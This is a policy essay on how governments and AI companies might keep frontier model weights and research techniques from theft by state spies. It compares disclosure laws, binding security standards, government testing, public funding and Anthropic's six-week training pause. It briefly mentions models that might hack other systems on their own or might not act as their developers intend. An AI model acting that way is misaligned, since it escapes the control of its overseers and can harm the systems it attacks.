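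Competition makes this worse. In 2024 Jeffrey guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, on top of up to five years of research, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If two rivals have equal budgets and only one spends a third on security, the other has 1.5 times as much left for everything else. If both spend it, neither falls behind, so a company that would never accept the cost alone might accept it if its rivals also had to pay.

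The guess of a third may be out of date. AI companies have grown enormously since 2024, and the cost of a shielded building doesn't rise with its owner's revenue. Slower research, however, costs a large company more than a small one.

A single careful company also does little to protect the public. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 27%. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 19%. It may not fall at all if the spies who would have attacked that company target the other two instead.

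### Disclosure duties

The lightest option is to make companies publish how they protect their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak security can still comply if it describes that security accurately.

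SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so an intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly without the developer having to report the theft. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is stricter. Signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office within days about serious security breaches, including thefts of weights.

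If every country had such a duty, the lack of known weight thefts would be much better evidence that none had happened. The duty still wouldn't reveal thefts that companies had missed, which are the kind a capable state is most likely to commit.

Companies can also write disclosures that satisfy the rule and do little else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". That may be too harsh, since a company can have ordinary legal reasons to separate binding promises from voluntary ones.

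Members of Congress can ask for information without a new law. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, sent letters to AI companies in September 2026, and Casar's letter to Anthropic led the company to disclose the dates of one incident. But a company can decline to answer an individual member, and any answer is the company's own account.

Outside inspectors can check that account, at some risk to the secrets. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". thezvi writes that AI companies usually give evaluators less access than this, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. This caution is reasonable, because an evaluator with an employee's access is one more insider for a spy to recruit. The risk is greater for insights,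 which an evaluator can remember and pass on, than for weights.

### Binding standards

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, went further in December 2026. Gupta reports her saying that AI companies could do a lot more on security and "should frankly be required to". A binding standard directly addresses the problem of competition, because every company under it has to pay for security.

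AI companies' voluntary promises have been modest. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a security level too low to stop a criminal group, for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's equivalent promise included no concrete security measures.

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a binding rule. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the code of practice asks each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Whether it also includes foreign intelligence services depends largely on which attackers the company expects.

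The US government has relied on cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 executive order, calls for protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. The order lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

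On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee.

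The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern how models behave, including whether they hack other systems. None of the accord's four layers, as reported, mentions stolen weights, so a company could apparently honour the accord without making its models any harder to steal. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

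Three bills in Congress have moved since October, and all were still proposals at the start of December:

- The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. NIST would have to publish them within a year of establishing them but would have no deadline for establishing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
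- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- The FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. One of its sponsors published a revised outline on 19 November.

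As MeriTalk describes it, the NSA's review would examine what a model can do rather than how well its developer protects it. A review just before release would also come late for preventing theft, because the weights exist from the first weeks of training.

Lawmakers from both parties want to add tighter limits on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill. This measure has the best prospects this year, though it would not protect any secrets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the push gained strength from the affair at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and returned to his job eleven days later. Export limits make stolen secrets less useful to a thief who is short of chips, but not to one who already has enough.

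Democrats will control both houses from January, but they have not settled how Congress will handle AI. If Congress did pass a security standard, someone would have to check that companies meet it. An inspector can confirm that a building has shielding and that two people approve each access to the weights. Confirming that the whole system would stop a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and most of the people who could do it work for governments.

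### Help that only a government can give

Jeffrey argues that hired testers can't tell a company whether it has reached SL5, because state attackers are much better than the best testers and can break laws that testers have to obey. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the logins of real insiders. Companies would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

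Governments also know things about the attackers that companies don't. For example, an intelligence agency may have evidence about whether a company faces routine state operations or a top-priority one. Brianna Rosen, who rated OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise. Nevo adds that key employees would need faster security clearances, since security teams can't use classified warnings they aren't allowed to read.

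Government vetting of staff could help where states have their largest advantage over criminals. Jeffrey notes that hiring laws limit what a private company can ask a candidate. Nevo suggests legal exceptions for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, citing the nuclear industry as a precedent. Unlike most other measures, better vetting would protect insights as well as weights.

Agencies may give less help than this. A warning can expose the informant or intercepted message behind it, and a zero-day used in a test might leak or have to be reported to the software's maker. An agency that also spies abroad may prefer to keep the zero-day for its own use. Governments have a mixed record of protecting themselves, and Jeffrey points out that attackers have breached both the NSA and the FBI. A government file on AI researchers' debts and foreign contacts would be as useful for blackmail as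 the 22 million personnel records that Chinese attackers took.

### Public money for SL5

Nevo wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year programme that would develop the tools for SL5 before anyone has to use them. Defence researchers would work on software that can be mathematically proved correct. Agencies would share or license anti-tamper technology that they have kept to themselves, and the Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware. The government would also study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilots and then full-scale sites. It would own the sites and run them with companies, as it does with its national laboratories.

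The essay calls the aim "optionality". Companies could keep working as they do now, but the country could raise their security quickly if a model turned out to matter for national security. Public funding makes sense for this research because any company could use the results, so no single company has a strong reason to pay for them.

IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, repeated the call in August 2026 and gave RAND's cost estimates for a secure centre that runs finished models. A proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. A leading company could clearly afford one. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and $345 million is less than half of one percent of that. However, Nevo expects full-scale SL5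 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars.

The programme could fail by producing tools that nobody adopts. It could also come too late for the model that most needs protection. IFP suggests moving very sensitive weights into a government facility if necessary, but that wouldn't undo a theft that took place while they were on an ordinary network.

### Holding back models

A company can also wait to create a model until it can guard it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

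Press accounts differed on whether the company was worried about theft or about what its models might do. Johnson describes the delay as a pause in releasing a model that people could misuse or that might hack systems on its own. The essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), treats these as separate decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's passage on the six weeks in full. The main reasons given there are the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

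Anthropic also paused the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay was therefore partly about theft and partly about the model's own conduct, but Amodei does not say how much each contributed. He says that no security incident prompted the delay.

Delaying training prevents theft more reliably than delaying release, because thieves can copy a finished model from the company's servers even if it is unreleased, but a model that hasn't been trained has no weights to steal. A training delay protects Anthropic's existing models only if the company improves its security in the meantime, and the company's research insights stay exposed because smaller-scale research continues.

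Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists some of those improvements. Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and replaced some outside software with its own. It is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and dozens have already moved. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Six weeks is far too short for the buildings and chips that SL5 requires, so the delay might bring the company closer to SL4 at best.

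Amodei calls the delay very substantial. He estimates that leading American companies are within a few months of each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the company had been listed for only eleven days, and one day's price change is weak evidence.

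Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably speak out if the pause were fake.

Amodei wants the law to apply the same principle to everyone by blocking the training or release of models above certain thresholds of ability until safety and security have improved to match. That would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone, at least among American companies. Legislators would have to set the thresholds and decide who judges whether security is good enough. They would also have to accept that developers in other countries might continue without pausing.

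### The options compared

| Option | Problem it addresses | Backers | How it can fail | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Outsiders can't see how well companies are defended | California, the EU, Amodei | Companies write for the rule; nobody reports a theft that nobody noticed | Weights |
| Binding standards | A careful company falls behind careless ones | Neuberger, Amodei | Compliance on paper only; foreign developers are exempt | Weights, which are easier to inspect |
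| Government help | Companies can't see or imitate state attackers | Rosen, Jeffrey, Nevo | Agencies hold back; vetting files become a target | Both |
| Public funding | No company has reason to pay for research that all can use | Nevo, IFP | Tools come too late or stay unused | Weights |
| Holding back models | A model becomes valuable before its defences are ready | Amodei | Rivals carry on; existing models stay exposed | Weights |

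The options work better together. A binding standard needs state-level testers to check compliance and publicly funded research to make its top level achievable. Disclosure costs the least, but it is mainly useful for showing whether the other measures are working.

### Does the ability leak anyway?

All this effort would be wasted if rivals could get the same abilities without stealing anything. In their advisory of 8 September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese firms of doing so through distillation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, two Republican committee chairmen repeated the charge in a November report that describes developers collecting other models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The chairmen's main proposal, a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, would limit where such models are used but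 wouldn't stop anyone from making them.

IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more. If both figures are right, distillation is cutting the lead nearly in half. The industry estimate may be high, because it comes from companies that want protection from distillation.

Weights are still worth stealing, because a theft could wipe out the remaining eight months at once. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, and companies increasingly hold back their most powerful models or limit who can use them. A thief who wants a model that never leaves the company, such as one that finds weaknesses in encryption, would have to steal its weights.

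Open models raise a similar doubt, since AISI found that the best of them trail closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. If a free model will match a stolen one in four months, a state might reasonably wait for the free one, and a company might reasonably question spending billions to protect such a short lead.

A lead of a few months matters more when abilities grow quickly. If AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months, as IFP reports, the leading model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model four months behind can, and about three times as long as one eight months behind. Defenders can use the lead to fix the flaws that the next free model will find. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, leaving American defenders about four months to prepare.

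The short life of a model also makes it easier to protect, because a company only has to keep the weights secret until they are no longer worth stealing. If a company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, free models with an eight-month lag would overtake a five-terabyte model long before a thief had finished copying it.

Both doubts are weaker for insights. A distilled model copies what the original can do but reveals much less about how its developer trained it. An open model shows that its makers have found good techniques of their own, but not necessarily the leading company's.

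### Slower work

Gupta reports that Rosen, who wants stronger protection, accepts that it could slow the development of AI models. If every American company had to comply, they could all lose ground to foreign rivals, though not to each other. If security slowed them all by 10% and changed nothing else, an eight-month lead over China would shrink by about 1.2 months a year. The lead would take more than six years to disappear, whereas the theft of the best model could remove most of it in a day.

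Nevo proposes preparing now and switching on the strictest measures later, so that research stays fast until the danger justifies slowing it. This depends on somebody recognising the right moment. The SL5 Task Force aims to make companies able to switch within six months, but a state could steal the weights much faster than that. Companies would also face the most commercial pressure just when they had to decide.

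Protecting insights slows research more than protecting weights does, because it limits what researchers can tell one another. A government worried about speed could therefore require SL4 for weights and less protection for insights, but this would leave techniques open to theft.

### Power in the hands of the state

Jeffrey supports heavy government involvement but is "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever made, citing documented cases of extreme abuse by governments. He also doubts a government could do the job alone, because most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which pay better and have less bureaucracy. He suggests a partnership between government and these companies, with ways to hold the government accountable, but admits he has no clear plan for one.

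Security is one reason to concentrate AI development in fewer organisations. If five companies each had a 5% chance a year of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23% a year. A single national project with twice the risk of any one company would have only a 10% chance. But a thief who broke into that project, or an official who misused it, would get everything.

This worry is more serious for some options than for others. A warning about a foreign hacking campaign gives the government almost no power over a company. Compulsory review by the NSA gives it more, since the agency would see powerful models before the public does and could delay their release. The agency would also learn which models are good at hacking, and hacking is part of its own work. Government-owned data centres would give the government the most power, because whoever guards the weights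 may also be able to use them.

Keeping techniques secret would burden people rather than machines, because a state would have to watch researchers' friendships, travel and next jobs. Some researchers would leave, and a foreign government might well be glad to hire them.

### Would a protected lead feed a race?

Supporters of security often argue that a longer lead gives companies time to be cautious. IFP expects that companies with a longer lead could shift computing power from building the next model to making it safe. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained Anthropic's delay this way, suggesting that the company felt able to slow down because Chinese developers had begun to fall behind.

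But a company doesn't have to use its lead this way. It could spend the extra months pulling further ahead, and its American rivals would still be close behind. According to WPXI, METR estimated a few weeks before the delay that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei himself wants legal limits on speed, which suggests that he doesn't expect a lead alone to make companies careful.

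Securing a lead could also alarm the country that is behind. A government that can copy its rival's models has some assurance that it won't fall far behind. If it loses that ability, it may spend more on its own programme or try to sabotage the models it can no longer steal. But a country that expects its work to be stolen also has a reason to rush, because it can't count on keeping its lead.

This worry is greater for insights than for weights, because a lead in technique carries over from one model to the next and can widen the gap each year. Rival governments also share an interest in keeping terrorist groups from getting a model that can help them build weapons. Protecting weights up to SL3 keeps such groups out without greatly reducing a capable state's access, so it gives that state little new reason to race.
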